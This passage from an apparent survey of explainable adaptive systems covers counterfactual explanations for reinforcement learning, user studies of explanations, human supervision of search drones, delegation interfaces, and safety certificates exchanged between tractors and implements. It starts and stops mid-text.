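GANterfactual-RL learns from recordings of the program's behaviour. One neural network alters a recorded situation so that the program would choose a different action. A second network is trained to tell altered situations from real ones, which pushes the first to make realistic alterations. After training, the first network needs only one quick calculation for each explanation.

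The three versions of RACCER use a simulator to search for an alternative that is only a few actions away, that the program could plausibly reach by its usual behaviour, and that does not depend on an unlikely chance event. RACCER-HTS explores a branching tree of possible actions. The other two keep a population of action sequences and repeatedly improve the best ones. RACCER-Advance starts from the present and looks for a future in which the decision would change, while RACCER-Rewind goes back a few steps and looks for a different past.

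Gajcin and colleagues tested all four on 100 situations where the choice of action mattered most:

| Method | Preparation | Time for one explanation | Physically possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | About 16 hours | Under 0.001 seconds | 82% |
| RACCER-Advance | None | 34.8 seconds | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | None | 70.7 seconds | 100% |
| RACCER-HTS | None | 191.2 seconds | 100% |

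The last column counts explanations that obey simple limits, such as a station holding no more bikes than it has room for. Nearly one in five of the fast method's explanations broke a limit. The slowest method changed the fewest features of the situation, which should make its explanations easier to read.

In live supervision, an explanation has to arrive while the operator still has time to use it. The DCAS operator had 50 seconds for a whole task. RACCER-Advance takes 35 seconds, which would leave 15 to read the explanation and act, and the two slower methods would finish too late. At the water plant, a full explanation saved 8.8 points before counting delay, and each minute of delay lost 2. Waiting 191 seconds and then reading for two minutes would lose 10.4 points, more than the explanation saved. With RACCER-Advance and the same reading time, there would still be a net gain of 3.6 points.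 A bike-sharing supervisor may be able to wait three minutes, because a van takes longer than that to cross a city.

The fast method suits a system that has stopped learning, although its speed makes it attractive for urgent decisions. Gajcin and colleagues trained the bike-moving program first and then explained its fixed behaviour. If the program had kept learning, the recordings would have shown how it used to behave, and 16 hours of new training might be out of date by the end. The search methods can query the program in its present form, but they need a simulator that can start from any chosen situation. The researchers had to add this ability even to their simulated scheme. One compromise would be to check the fast method's results against the physical limits and the current program, discard those that fail, and leave the slow search for later review.

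Speed matters only if the explanations help. *ACTER* (2024), an earlier project on counterfactuals for learned behaviour, showed people crashes from a simulated motorway, along with explanations of what the driving program could have done differently. The explanations did not help non-experts diagnose and correct the failures. Each crash resulted from several actions in a long chain of events. A bike transfer is a simpler decision, so counterfactuals might work better there, but the bike-sharing study evaluated the explanations themselves, not what people learn from them.

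### Guessing what a game-playing agent is trying to do

An engineer may know which reward a system received and still not know what goal it learned to pursue. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations reveal that goal. They trained four agents (programs that act on their own) to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man. One received rewards for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for surviving. The fourth lost reward for as long as it stayed alive, so it learned to die quickly.

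The researchers recruited 100 people online. Each person saw four methods of explanation and answered four questions about each method. Each question asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. People who guessed would get 25 per cent of answers right on average, and about five in 100 of them would get at least three of the four questions about a given method right.

| Explanation | Correct answers | People with at least three of four right | Felt understanding, out of 5 |
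|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 44 | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 9 | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 8 | 3.50 |
| Picture highlighting what most influenced its next action | 22.5% | 5 | 3.23 |

Only the video let people do clearly better than chance on every goal. The reward chart came second because of the agent whose goal was to die, which was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus signs. They got about half of the questions about that agent right and about 30 per cent of the others. The highlighted picture misled people. Their most common answer was wrong for every goal, perhaps because the parts of the screen they thought important were different from those that most affected the neural network's output.

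Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They said they were confident or very confident in just over half of their answers, and got 38 per cent of those right, compared with 31 per cent of the rest. When they were given the sentence about the next action, only 21 per cent of their very confident answers were right. They also felt they understood this sentence almost as well as the video, although the video led to nearly twice as many correct answers. Towers and colleagues cite two earlier studies, with different tasks and explanations, that also found poor performance combined with high confidence.

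These results are consistent with the 76 per cent that people scored with the web-service dashboard. The dashboard names each goal and charts its influence, so people could often answer by finding the right part of the screen. The game players had to infer an unnamed goal, usually from one picture or sentence. They were also less likely to know the technology, and several were confused about the task. An engineer checking a learning system needs to read its current trade-offs, which seems achievable with a good display. The engineer also needs to recognise when the system has learned something other than what the owner wanted, and the evidence that people can do this is much weaker.

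The video's success is encouraging for methods that replay a system's history, since the video lets people watch what the agent does next. But the recording comes from training, and a system that keeps learning may have abandoned the strategy it shows. A supervisor would need to know how old the recording is and whether the system would still act that way.

### Feeling sure and predicting correctly

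People can feel strongly that they understand a system even when they could not say what it will do next. That impression may come from a clear layout or a familiar word. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should test what people can do with an explanation as well as asking what they think of it. Only 16 of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning included a user study, according to a survey that Towers and colleagues cite.

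Gyevnar and Towers describe several tests with right and wrong answers, and each would work for the web service. An engineer could see the current traffic and response times and predict the service's next action. They could identify its goal for the next few steps, such as lowering the load before restoring the extras. They could match several copies of the service, trained with different rewards, to their goals. Or they could say what would have to change for the service to add a server.

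Predicting the next action is the simplest test, but a good score can be misleading. In the surge scenario, the service made no change for seven steps in a row, so a person who answered "no change" at each of the first 13 steps would be right more than half the time. Goals are harder to guess by repeating one answer, but testing whether people can identify them requires training several versions of the system. Tests of short-term aims lack an agreed way to establish the right answer. An explanation may also give the answer away, for example by naming the next action when people have to predict it.

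To test whether a dashboard helps its operators, a company could pick 20 moments from the service's records, hide what happened next, and ask one group to predict it with the dashboard and another without. If the service made no change in 11 of the 20, someone who always predicted "no change" would get 11 right, so operators would need to beat that score. If the group with the dashboard averaged 15 correct predictions and the group without it averaged 12, the dashboard would have added three. The company could also ask operators how sure they are of each answer. If they say 90 per cent on average but get 75 per cent right, they are overconfident and may fail to check when they should.

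The company would have to measure again after a major adaptation, as the water plant would with its veto rates. If the average score fell to 11, which an operator could get by always answering "no change", the operators would need retraining even if they still felt sure, or the service would have to change less at a time.

Operators' opinions are still worth collecting, because people may not use a display they find confusing. In the study of the web-service dashboard, participants gave favourable answers to 64 per cent of the questions about its usefulness but only 53 per cent about its ease of use, and nearly a third expected trouble learning to operate it. These answers help a designer decide what to fix, but they cannot show that users understand the service.

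### Systems that explain themselves

In all these methods, somebody has to open a dashboard or ask for an explanation. A self-explaining system would detect by itself when something needs explaining. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, expect such a system to suit each explanation to its recipient, whether a user, a developer or another machine. Ideally, it could explain its past, present and future behaviour at different levels of detail.

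This is broader than explaining a neural network. When the web service drops its extras, a reader of the site may need to know only that traffic is high and that the extras will return. The values inside the network would not help them. Publishing all of a system's internal values doesn't explain anything by itself, because the recipient still has to work out what they mean.

One design, MAB-EX, adapts the MAPE-K loop to this purpose. The letters stand for monitor, analyse, build and explain. In the web service, it might work as follows:

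1. The monitoring stage records that traffic rose, that two servers stopped and that the extras went off.
2. The analysis stage finds that removing servers during a surge is unusual enough to need an explanation, and looks for the factors that mattered.
3. The building stage uses a model of causes and effects to connect them: without extras, each page takes less computing, so fewer servers are enough.
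4. The last stage presents the result. The operator might get one line with a link to the values, and the developer the full chart.

The second stage has to identify what will surprise a person. Some researchers use anomaly detection, which flags behaviour that differs from the normal pattern, and then group the flagged events by similar causes. This can fail in a system that learns. If the system has removed servers in every surge for a month, that behaviour matches its normal pattern and no longer triggers an explanation, though a new operator would find it just as strange. The analysis would need a record of what each operator has seen.

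The third stage is harder, because data from a running system mostly show which events occur together. If the service always drops its extras just before response times improve, the model may attribute the improvement to dropping them when the real cause was lighter traffic. Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that XRL-DINE's explanations are not yet causal either, and suggest checking whether the program relies on coincidental patterns. The delay before a new server starts makes causes even harder to identify, because the server's benefit may arrive several steps after the decision, when the service has already done something else.

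Beyer and colleagues review how close existing systems come to the ideal. Their search in April 2025 found 507 publications, and they kept 105 after reading the full text of the most likely candidates. Most of the approaches were concepts, with few practical implementations. The search used terms such as "self-explain" and "self-diagnose", so it may have missed systems that explain their adaptations but use other terms for it. The review also proposes levels of self-explainability, modelled on the levels of autonomy, to classify systems by how far they can explain themselves.

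Beyer and colleagues also found no accepted standard for evaluating self-explanation, so a developer can call a system self-explaining without having tested whether its explanations help anyone predict its behaviour. Prediction tests would be a reasonable start, but they would have to cover when the system explains itself as well as how it words the explanations. If it explains only the adaptations that operators already expect, operators will predict those well and still misjudge the rest.

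## Supervising a team of search drones

A person supervising several search drones may have to understand two decisions within a few seconds, and a life may depend on one of them, whereas the engineer who reviewed the web service could spend as long as necessary on one decision. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) sets out where people should take part when drones adapt by themselves. Its examples come from Drone Response, an emergency search system developed at the University of Notre Dame. *Human-Machine Teaming with small Unmanned Aerial Systems in a MAPE-K Environment* (Cleland-Huang, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) extends the design and describes a crash during one of the team's flights.

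### One search, stage by stage

Suppose five drones are looking for a swimmer missing in a river. Drone Response shows their tasks as coloured tokens on a chart. In one example, two drones are searching, a third is watching an area, a fourth has detected a victim, and a fifth is waiting to make a delivery. Each drone runs its own MAPE-K loop on board, so it can change its height, speed or task without waiting for anyone. A wider loop covers the whole team, including the people, who can contribute at every stage:

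| Stage | What a drone does alone | What a person can add | What the screen has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Reads its camera, position and battery | Facts that it cannot sense, such as the colour of the swimmer's shirt | Each drone's position, task and video |
| Analyse | Scores a possible sighting | A judgement of whether the video shows a person | The request, with the video |
| Plan | Chooses a new height, route or task | A different goal, or a change to part of the plan | What the drone intends to do, and why |
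| Execute | Flies the new plan | Manual control for a task that the drone can't do | Whether a drone needs a person to take over |

For example, a drone detects fog, so it flies lower and slower to keep its camera useful. It sends the operator a short explanation, generated from a template with spaces for the event, the change and the reason. The operator knows that a storm is approaching and tells the drone to return to its original speed but stay low. This is a finer intervention than the veto at the water plant, because the operator rejects only part of the adaptation. To do that, the operator needs to know that the changes in height and speed are separate.

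Cleland-Huang and colleagues name three requirements for this kind of teamwork. The first is transparency about what a drone is doing and what it will do next. The task chart mostly shows what the drone is doing now. The second is support for human thinking. Drone Response always displays essential alerts, but shows the others in order of priority and only up to a maximum number. The third is coordination, which includes disabling buttons for actions that are no longer possible. For example, an operator can't ask for video from a drone that has switched off its camera to save power on the way home.

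The 2022 paper uses the delivery of a flotation device to distinguish teaming from older arrangements. A person in the loop would dispatch the drone, and a person on the loop could cancel a delivery the drone had started. In teaming, the person and the drone share what they know and decide together, because dropping the device could interfere with a rescue boat about to arrive. But a joint decision still needs a rule for when the person does not answer.

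Drone Response's camera software gives each sighting a confidence score, which estimates how likely the object is to be a person, and a reliability score, which falls when the image is noisy or unlike the training data. If reliability is low, the drone asks the operator to confirm or reject the sighting. In one version of the procedure, a drone that gets no answer in time decides for itself. In a later version, the drone doesn't act on a sighting with low scores unless the operator confirms it. If the operator doesn't answer, a drone could therefore follow a floating log in the first version or pass a drowning swimmer in the later one.

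The 2024 paper also proposes a score for how busy the operator is:

workload = 4 × drones in the air + recent alerts + time taken to answer requests

Each alert adds 1, 2 or 3 points to the score, depending on how serious it is, and loses 30 per cent of its weight at every time step. Suppose four drones are flying, which gives 16 points. A new serious alert adds 3, a medium one from two steps ago adds about 1, and a request that took five steps to answer adds 5, for a total of 25. If the score passed a threshold such as 60, the drones could send notices instead of requesting decisions.

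With these weights, even a serious alert at every step would add at most 10 points. The operator of four drones would need another 34 points from slow answers to reach the threshold, so someone who answers quickly but carelessly might never reach it. The rule would also move the operator from in the loop to on the loop at the busiest moment, when they are least likely to notice a bad decision in time to cancel it. Cleland-Huang and colleagues had not tested the score with people, and by 2024 they had not built it into the full system.

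The drones adapt their height, speed, route and task, and could use the workload score to adapt how often they ask for help. In one step, a person can confirm a sighting, approve a launch, change part of a drone's plan or take manual control. The person can see a map, the task chart, video and alerts with explanations. The 2024 design leaves at least ten seconds between requests about sightings, but a conflict over flight controls requires commands less than half a second apart.

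### When a person and a drone undo each other's decisions

A pilot was flying one of the Notre Dame team's drones manually, like an aeroplane, when it raised a critical low-battery alert. The pilot switched to hovering to land at once, but the low battery also triggered an automatic return to the launch point, which made the drone climb. The pilot overrode the climb but then had to land from a much greater height, and the motors failed on the way down. Cleland-Huang and colleagues think the drone would probably have landed safely if the autopilot had not intervened.

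Both responses to the battery were reasonable, like the corrections that a pilot and an adaptive flight controller make for the same fault. Cleland-Huang and colleagues call such a conflict a tug-of-war and compare it with the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. In both crashes, software that had miscalculated the aircraft's angle pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. Software has an advantage in such conflicts because it acts faster.

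In 2022 the team suggested detecting the cycle and restricting the drone's autonomy until a person restored it. The 2024 paper has a more selective method for disputed sightings. If the operator rejects one, the software takes the rejection and the location into account when it scores later sightings. Repeated reports of the same log eventually fall below the threshold and stop. But an operator who rejects a sighting of a real swimmer could make the drone less likely to report that swimmer again. A time limit on each rejection would reduce this risk, in line with Herrmann's view that interventions should be temporary.

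### Explanations from two drones at once

Firefighters who watched a simulated mission asked why a drone was flying where it was, and how they could know it had recognised a person in the water. Drones could display an explanation every time they adapt, but each explanation takes some of the supervisor's attention. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested how much explanation to put on the screen.

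The researchers started with 26 students taking a course on drone software, 83 per cent of whom could not understand or check all the simultaneous events. The students wanted shorter messages, and one asked for the relevant information in one place. The researchers therefore put a brief statement of the event and the drone's response beside its icon on the map. A larger box, with video frames and details of the change in flight, now appeared only if the drone's confidence was low. When confidence was high, a coloured border around the drone's status panel showed that it was adapting.

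The main study used five recorded missions of about 90 seconds each. The researchers recruited 78 people online who had no experience operating drones, and showed each of them one mission. Seven experts, including pilots and developers, watched all five. The video froze after a drone explained its behaviour, and the participants described what was happening. The table gives results for the 78 non-experts.

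| Mission | Average share of questions about the situation answered correctly | Median workload score |
|---|---|---|
| One drone tracks an object that it has misidentified as a person | 23% | 66 |
| One drone correctly detects mist and flies lower and slower | 62.5% | 72.5 |
| One drone finds a person while another reports mist that isn't there, with brief explanations | 39.5% | 86 |
| The same two events, with detailed explanations | 32% | 84.5 |
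| One drone asks for manual control while another changes its route | 49% | 74 |

When two drones acted at once, 64 per cent of participants noticed both events and understood the responses with brief explanations, compared with 48 per cent with detailed ones. With detailed explanations, only a quarter recognised that one drone had switched from searching to tracking. Workload scores were almost the same, so participants missed more without feeling busier. But only about 16 people watched each mission, so the gap between 64 and 48 per cent is only two or three people. The comparison suggests that extra detail can do harm, but the sample is too small to show how much.

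Participants' comments fit this result. They complained most often that things happened too fast, and they remembered about four details however many events there were. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend limiting an explanation to four critical pieces of information. They also found that some events mattered much more to supervisors than others. Experts paid more attention to the possible victim than to the mist, and one said that weather detection did not seem important enough for an alert. When a blinking icon marked a drone that needed manual control, six of the seven experts noticed the failure and said they would take over.

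People often missed errors in the explanations, even when the explanations were brief. In the mission with the misidentified object, 87.5 per cent of non-experts could describe what the drone was doing, but most did not recognise that it was responding to something that was not there. Five of the seven experts also accepted that there was a person in the scene. When two events coincided, only about a fifth of non-experts reported checking the video from both drones.

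Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people more inclined to accept the drones' errors. Their experiment cannot establish this, because every mission included an explanation. People did worse when a drone was wrong, but they might have done just as badly with no explanation. The rule for choosing the detailed box also withheld video frames that could have exposed a mistake, because the drone that reported the false mist with a brief explanation did so at high confidence. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang later recommend considering the consequences of an action as well as its uncertainty, which would at least give priority to a confident but mistaken sighting of a victim.

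The form of the information may matter as much as its length. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes a simulated battle in which software helped people choose which friendly unit should engage which enemy. The software's errors sharply reduced the accuracy of people's decisions when it recommended or ranked choices, but not when it listed possible pairings with facts such as distances. Bad recommendations did more harm when the software was right 80 per cent of the time than when it was right 60 per cent, because people had less reason to check the more reliable software. For a search drone, this favours "possible person, check this image" over "victim detected", at least when the operator has time to look.

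### Calling a play

Even with better explanations, an operator still has many small decisions to make. The operator could instead give the whole team a larger instruction. Miller and Parasuraman, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, borrow the idea of a play from team sports. A play is a named manoeuvre that every member knows, so a few words can start a complicated series of actions.

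*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) describes a play called "Overfly target", which sends an aircraft to photograph a place. The play contains smaller tasks, such as launching an aircraft, flying to the target and taking the picture. The flight to the target is divided into waypoints, which are positions the aircraft must pass through. The operator can call the whole play and let planning software fill in the rest, command only the flight to the target, or enter each waypoint. In the river search, the operator might call "search the east bank", require the orange drone to take part, and leave the routes and heights to the software.

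Miller separates the breadth of a task from the software's authority over it. There are seven levels of authority. At the top, the software does the task without reporting back. At the next three levels, it must report what it did, let the supervisor override it, or wait for approval. Below these, it may only recommend a plan, or only comment on the person's plan. At the lowest level, it has no part in the task. Different parts of one play can have different levels. For example, the drones could have full authority to fly to a swimmer but need approval to drop a flotation device. An operator can therefore give a broad command and still control the one step that could injure someone.

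Miller also distinguishes the resources that go with a task. Permission to search the bank with two drones grants less autonomy than permission to use all five, even if the instructions are otherwise identical.

Miller and Parasuraman argue that this kind of delegation requires the supervisor and the software to share a model of the tasks. Adaptation can undermine that shared model. If the drones learn to search a bank in a different pattern but the play keeps its name, a supervisor who calls it may get a search they didn't expect.

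A preview can reveal the difference before the drones fly. *Enhancing Human-in-the-Loop Adaptive Systems through Digital Twins and VR Interfaces* (Yigitbas, Karakaya and colleagues, 2021) describes one for a robot arm. In virtual reality, the operator could either record the arm's path or place virtual blocks in their final positions and let a planner work out the moves. In the second case, a virtual copy of the arm carried out the plan first, and the real arm moved only after the operator approved. A supervisor could preview a drone search the same way, but the preview would go out of date if fog forced the drones to adapt.

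*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) tested plays in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. Depending on the experiment, they could use plays, control robots manually by setting waypoints, or do both.

In the first experiment, the opponent was unpredictably offensive or defensive. The interface with plays made missions shorter and more often successful. In the second, people did best when they could switch freely between plays and manual control, although they reported a slightly higher workload. This is good evidence against forcing operators to work at a single level of control. A plausible reason is that plays save time in familiar situations, while waypoints let the operator handle situations that no play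 fits.

The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how broad a command could be and in whether a play could apply to one robot or several. Flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots, but not with eight. Perhaps people with eight robots had no time to use the extra choices. If so, a search team flying many drones could not rely on manual control to make up for a badly chosen play. Parasuraman and colleagues also simulated the operators' tasks on a computer, and the simulated changes in workload closely matched those participants reported. Designers could therefore estimate the workload of a new interface before testing it on people.

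### Who should change the division of work?

In RoboFlag, the person decided when to use automation, which Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo call adaptable automation. They call automation adaptive when the system itself changes how much of the work it does, a narrower sense than elsewhere in this field. The drone system would be adaptive in this sense, because it would use the workload score to take decisions away from a busy operator without being told to.

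Adaptive automation adjusts itself, so it can help an operator who is too busy to arrange help. But the operator may not realise that a drone now acts without approval, and may spend time working out who is responsible for what. Skilled operators may also refuse to let a computer decide when they need help. With adaptable automation, operators make the changes themselves, so they know what they have handed over. Choosing between the two is partly a tradeoff between predictability and the operator's workload.

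Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report an experiment that favoured adaptive automation. Each participant identified targets seen by an aerial drone, rerouted a ground vehicle around obstacles, answered messages and watched a map for changes. Some had no help, while others got software that identified the targets, either at a fixed point in the mission or only if they had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map. Both kinds of help reduced workload and improved people's awareness of the map, but awareness was better when the help depended on performance. In an earlier study of military air traffic controllers, a planning aid reduced workload more when it came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on.

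These studies compare adaptive automation with fixed automation, and RoboFlag compares flexible control by a person with more restricted control. None tested whether the person or the system should change the automation. The target-recognition software also took over one well-defined task, which is easier to follow than five drones changing roles. Measuring performance can take from tens of seconds to many minutes, and a swimmer could drown in that time.

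Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend that operators be able to set the conditions for automation before a mission. During the mission, the system should at first either ask permission to take over a task or announce that it will do so unless the operator objects. It should act without permission only in specific emergencies. For example, a search team could agree beforehand that drones may avoid collisions by themselves but must give notice before they stop asking about sightings.

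How much explanation people need depends on their trust in a system as well as on its autonomy. Drones in Drone Response have to lease a tunnel of air before they fly, to avoid collisions. While testing this feature, the team wanted a message about every request and watched every flight. Once they had validated it, they wanted neither the messages nor the requests for permission, and the system now hides the leases unless someone asks. They wanted less explanation even though the drones had gained autonomy, because they had come to trust the result. The firefighters, who were new to the drones, wanted reasons even for an ordinary flight path.

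This is one team's experience with a feature it built, and none of these studies measured how much explanation people want at different degrees of autonomy. Still, it suggests that messages should depend on how familiar a behaviour is to the person watching. This is harder with systems that keep adapting, because a behaviour may change after people have turned off the messages about it. A substantial change to the leasing software would be a good reason to turn its messages back on for a while.

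Trust can also come from checking adaptations mathematically. Lestingi, Bersani and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive self-adaptation and assurance of explainable Human–Machine Teaming*, present AdaptEASE, a method they tested on simulated missions for healthcare robots. Before a mission, it estimates the likely outcomes of many possible missions by statistical model checking, which runs a formal model repeatedly and counts how often the mission succeeds. It uses these results to train a faster program that predicts outcomes during the mission and identifies which factors improve or worsen them. If the predicted outcome is poor, AdaptEASE chooses an adaptation that balances the robots' performance against people's comfort. The slower model checking then tests that choice while the mission continues.

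Lestingi and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 mission configurations, and the slower check confirmed an improvement in 75 per cent of them. The check is necessary because it did not confirm an improvement in the other quarter, but its result may arrive after the robot has acted. In a river search, a drone could safely change height based on the fast prediction and change back if the check failed. Dropping a flotation device is irreversible, so the drone would have to wait for the check, or for a person who can see the rescue boat, before dropping one.

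## Explaining a change to another machine: safety certificates between tractors and implements

Machines that work with an adaptive system depend on how it behaves, so they may need an account of its changes, just as people do. Farm machinery is an example, because a farmer may couple a tractor from one manufacturer to an implement from another. A round baler, for instance, picks up rows of cut hay and rolls them into bales. With tractor implement automation, the baler controls the tractor's speed and steering to suit the hay, and stops the tractor when a bale is ready to come out.

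Neither manufacturer is responsible for the combination of tractor and implement. The first products of this kind worked only in combinations that the manufacturers had analysed together, and there are far too many combinations to analyse them all. *Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems* (Trapp, 2015) describes an alternative, the conditional safety certificate. Each machine carries a certificate that software can evaluate. The machines compare certificates when the farmer connects them, and again when something relevant changes.

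### Two sound changes that are unsafe together

Suppose a scanner on the front of the tractor detects people up to 4 metres ahead. The tractor travels at 8 km/h and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The hay then gets thinner, so the baler raises the speed to 12 km/h to keep its intake steady. Meanwhile, the tractor detects wet ground and halves its braking to avoid a skid. Ignoring the delay before the brakes act, the stopping distance is speed² ÷ (2 × braking):

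| | Normal braking | Gentle braking |
|---|---|---|
| 8 km/h | 1.2 m | 2.5 m |
| 12 km/h | 2.8 m | 5.6 m |

The tractor can still stop within 4 metres after either change alone, but not after both. If the baler's engineers had tested the higher speed with normal braking, and the tractor's engineers had tested gentle braking at the usual speed, both tests would have passed. In the drone crash described earlier, the pilot and the autopilot were responding to the same low battery. Here the changes have different causes, so nothing prompts either machine to check whether the other has changed.

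If the tractor sent its new braking figure to the baler, the baler could keep the speed to about 10 km/h without any information about the wet ground.

### Guarantees and demands

A certificate lists what a machine guarantees and what it demands from its partner in return. In one of Trapp's examples, a tractor lets an implement command its acceleration. The tractor can demand that each command stay within 0.5 metres per second squared of the intended value, and it opens the interface only if the implement's certificate guarantees this. Each guarantee also has an integrity level, which expresses how much confidence the evidence supports. On the agricultural scale, level d is stricter than level c.

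Engineers decide which failures the certificates should cover by asking what would happen if each shared function were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value. A hazard table in EMC2's *WP6*, from a European research project, applies this method to baling. Unwanted hydraulic flow, for example, can open the baler's rear gate when it must stay shut. The cause could be a faulty sensor or control unit in either machine. Manufacturers need a common list of such failures because the software can match a guarantee to a demand only if both are written in the same terms.

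A certificate contains several variants in order of preference, because a single fixed set of demands would rarely match what an unfamiliar machine guarantees. The software uses the first variant whose conditions are all true. For the best variant in Trapp's baler example, the tractor must meet demands about steering, speed and the power take-off, the rotating shaft that drives the baler. A check must also confirm that a lock against moving off from a standstill still works. The baler then guarantees at level d that it will not set a standing tractor in motion, and most other properties at level c. If no variant applies, the baler guarantees nothing, and nobody should use the combination where safety depends on it.

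Safety experts assess all the variants in advance, so they approve a range of permitted changes. In the field, the machines adapt by switching between prepared configurations. At one step, the driver can choose a version of the baling program or start it, and a terminal in the cab shows whether the checks succeeded. The driver has time to confirm by hand while the machines are stationary. But at 12 km/h the tractor covers more than 3 metres a second, so the machines have to respond to a sudden fault by themselves.

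### One sensor fault, step by step

The following illustration adds a middle variant to Trapp's example. At first, the tractor guarantees steering, speed and power take-off at level c, and the baler controls all three. Mud then gets into the steering-angle sensor, and its readings start to disagree with those of a backup. One of the tractor's run-time checks fails, so its certificate falls back to a variant that guarantees steering only at level b.

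The tractor sends the new level to the baler. The baler's best variant requires level c for steering, so that variant no longer applies. The next variant requires level c only for speed and the power take-off, and its conditions are still met. The baler therefore keeps control of the speed but gives up the steering.

| Tractor's guarantee for steering | Tractor's guarantee for speed and power take-off | Standstill lock | What the baler may control |
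|---|---|---|---|
| c | c | Works | Steering, speed and power take-off |
| b | c | Works | Speed and power take-off |
| b | b | Works | Nothing |
| c | c | Failed | Nothing |

The certificates determine which functions remain, but engineers have to design the transition separately. A driver who has been watching the hay for an hour may not be ready to steer immediately. It is probably safer to stop the tractor first and let the driver restart it with manual steering. Trapp lists both switching to a safe state and reducing function as possible responses.

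The exchange can also use measured quantities instead of letters. Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute for software engineering, describes a robot arm that works beside a person. The workspace guarantees a minimum time before someone could reach the arm, based on sensors and fixed barriers, and the arm can move faster if a light load lets it stop sooner. Suppose a sensor fails and the guaranteed time falls from 1 second to 0.5. An arm that needs 0.4 seconds to stop can carry on, but a heavily loaded one that needs 0.6 has to slow down. One condition in this certificate is manual approval, so a person's decision can be an input to the same logic.

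### Failures that matching certificates can miss

Trapp warns that safe machines can form an unsafe combination even when they meet all of each other's demands. For example, the baler might check for errors by comparing the tractor's speed reading with one from a separate device. If both readings depend on the same satellite receiver, a single fault could corrupt them equally, and the baler would not detect it.

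Trapp proposes a way to check that two readings are independent. Each service lists everything it depends on, then requests the same list from the services that supply it, until there are no more dependencies. If the two final lists share an item, the readings are not independent and the check fails. The machines would run this check only at the start or when a connection changes, but they could monitor some other conditions continuously.

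No check can catch a failure that nobody put on the common list. If the manufacturers had not thought of braking, the certificates in the wet-ground example would still match, even though the tractor would need 5.6 metres to stop.

### Why a wind turbine ignored its command

Certificates are meant to prevent mismatches between machines, but when one happens anyway, the other machine may need an explanation. *Self-Explanation in Systems of Systems* (Fey, Fränzle and Drechsler, 2022) gives a formal account in which the recipient of an explanation can be a person or another technical system. According to *On the Origins of Self-Explainability in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Akbari and Drechsler, 2026), that account separates the explainer, the recipient and the component that produces the explanation, and covers how to resolve conflicting beliefs. An explanation then in effect updates the recipient's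 knowledge, and what it should contain depends on what the recipient already knows.

*Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems* (Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey, 2026) turns this idea into an algorithm. In its main example, a wind park's control system orders a turbine into normal operation, but the turbine adjusts its blades instead because the wind is too strong. The example sets the wind-speed limit at 100 metres per second, about four times the speed at which real turbines usually shut down, so it tests the logic rather than realistic operation.

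The algorithm combines the park's expectations, the turbine's assumptions and the requirement that both end in the same state. If these cannot all be true, it removes the turbine's conflicting assumptions one at a time until the rest are consistent. The removed assumptions are the explanation. Here, removing "the wind speed is above the limit" is enough.

Often more than one explanation would work, and even between machines, the best one depends on what the recipient can do with it. In a second example, a traffic controller orders a driverless car to proceed, but the car detects a pedestrian and stops. Removing the assumption that there is a pedestrian resolves the conflict, but so would removing the rule that the car stops for pedestrians. The algorithm uses weights to decide which assumption to remove first. The pedestrian is the more useful explanation for a traffic controller, which can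 wait and repeat the order. An engineer investigating why the car stops too often might need the rule.

The algorithm took 0.22 seconds with a turbine model of 10 states and 71.5 seconds with one of 31 states, where it had to examine longer sequences of events. Adding cars increased the running time much less, and ten cars took 0.6 seconds. Alkhiyami and colleagues consider solving these problems during live operation infeasible, and plan to store explanations for situations they expect to cause trouble. As with certificate variants, engineers would have to anticipate each situation. The experiments showed that the algorithm finds the responsible assumption, but did not test whether a wind park makes better decisions after receiving it.

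### Does a certificate explain anything?

Trapp distinguishes a certificate, which states that a guarantee holds, from a safety case, which contains the argument and evidence for why it holds. Beyer and colleagues' review, discussed earlier, gives a stricter test by defining an explanation of behaviour as including the conditions behind it, at least one reason, and the behaviour that followed. By this test, a certificate is not an explanation. A message that the tractor's steering has dropped from level c to level b gives the baler new information, as an ordinary sensor reading would, but no reason for the drop.

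Because the message leaves out the reasons, the baler can act on it immediately, without interpreting an argument about a steering system it has no model of. Competing manufacturers can also keep their internal designs private and use their own methods to show that their machines are safe. Trapp considers this separation essential if the approach is to work for large groups of machines.

Reasons are useful when the recipient has to plan ahead. If mud caused the downgrade, automatic steering could be back in five minutes, but if the sensor has broken, the baler should plan the rest of the day without it. Similarly, a wind park that receives "the wind is too strong" from one turbine can predict that neighbouring turbines will soon stop following orders too, and can arrange for power from elsewhere. It could not predict this if told only that the turbine's guarantee had changed. A certificate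 could include a standard code for the cause and an expected duration without revealing the full safety argument.

People and machines also need the same information in different forms. Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019), in *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, give the example of a log of traffic messages, which would explain a detour to an engineer but not to an ordinary driver. For the muddy sensor, the two messages might be:

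| Recipient | Message | Use |
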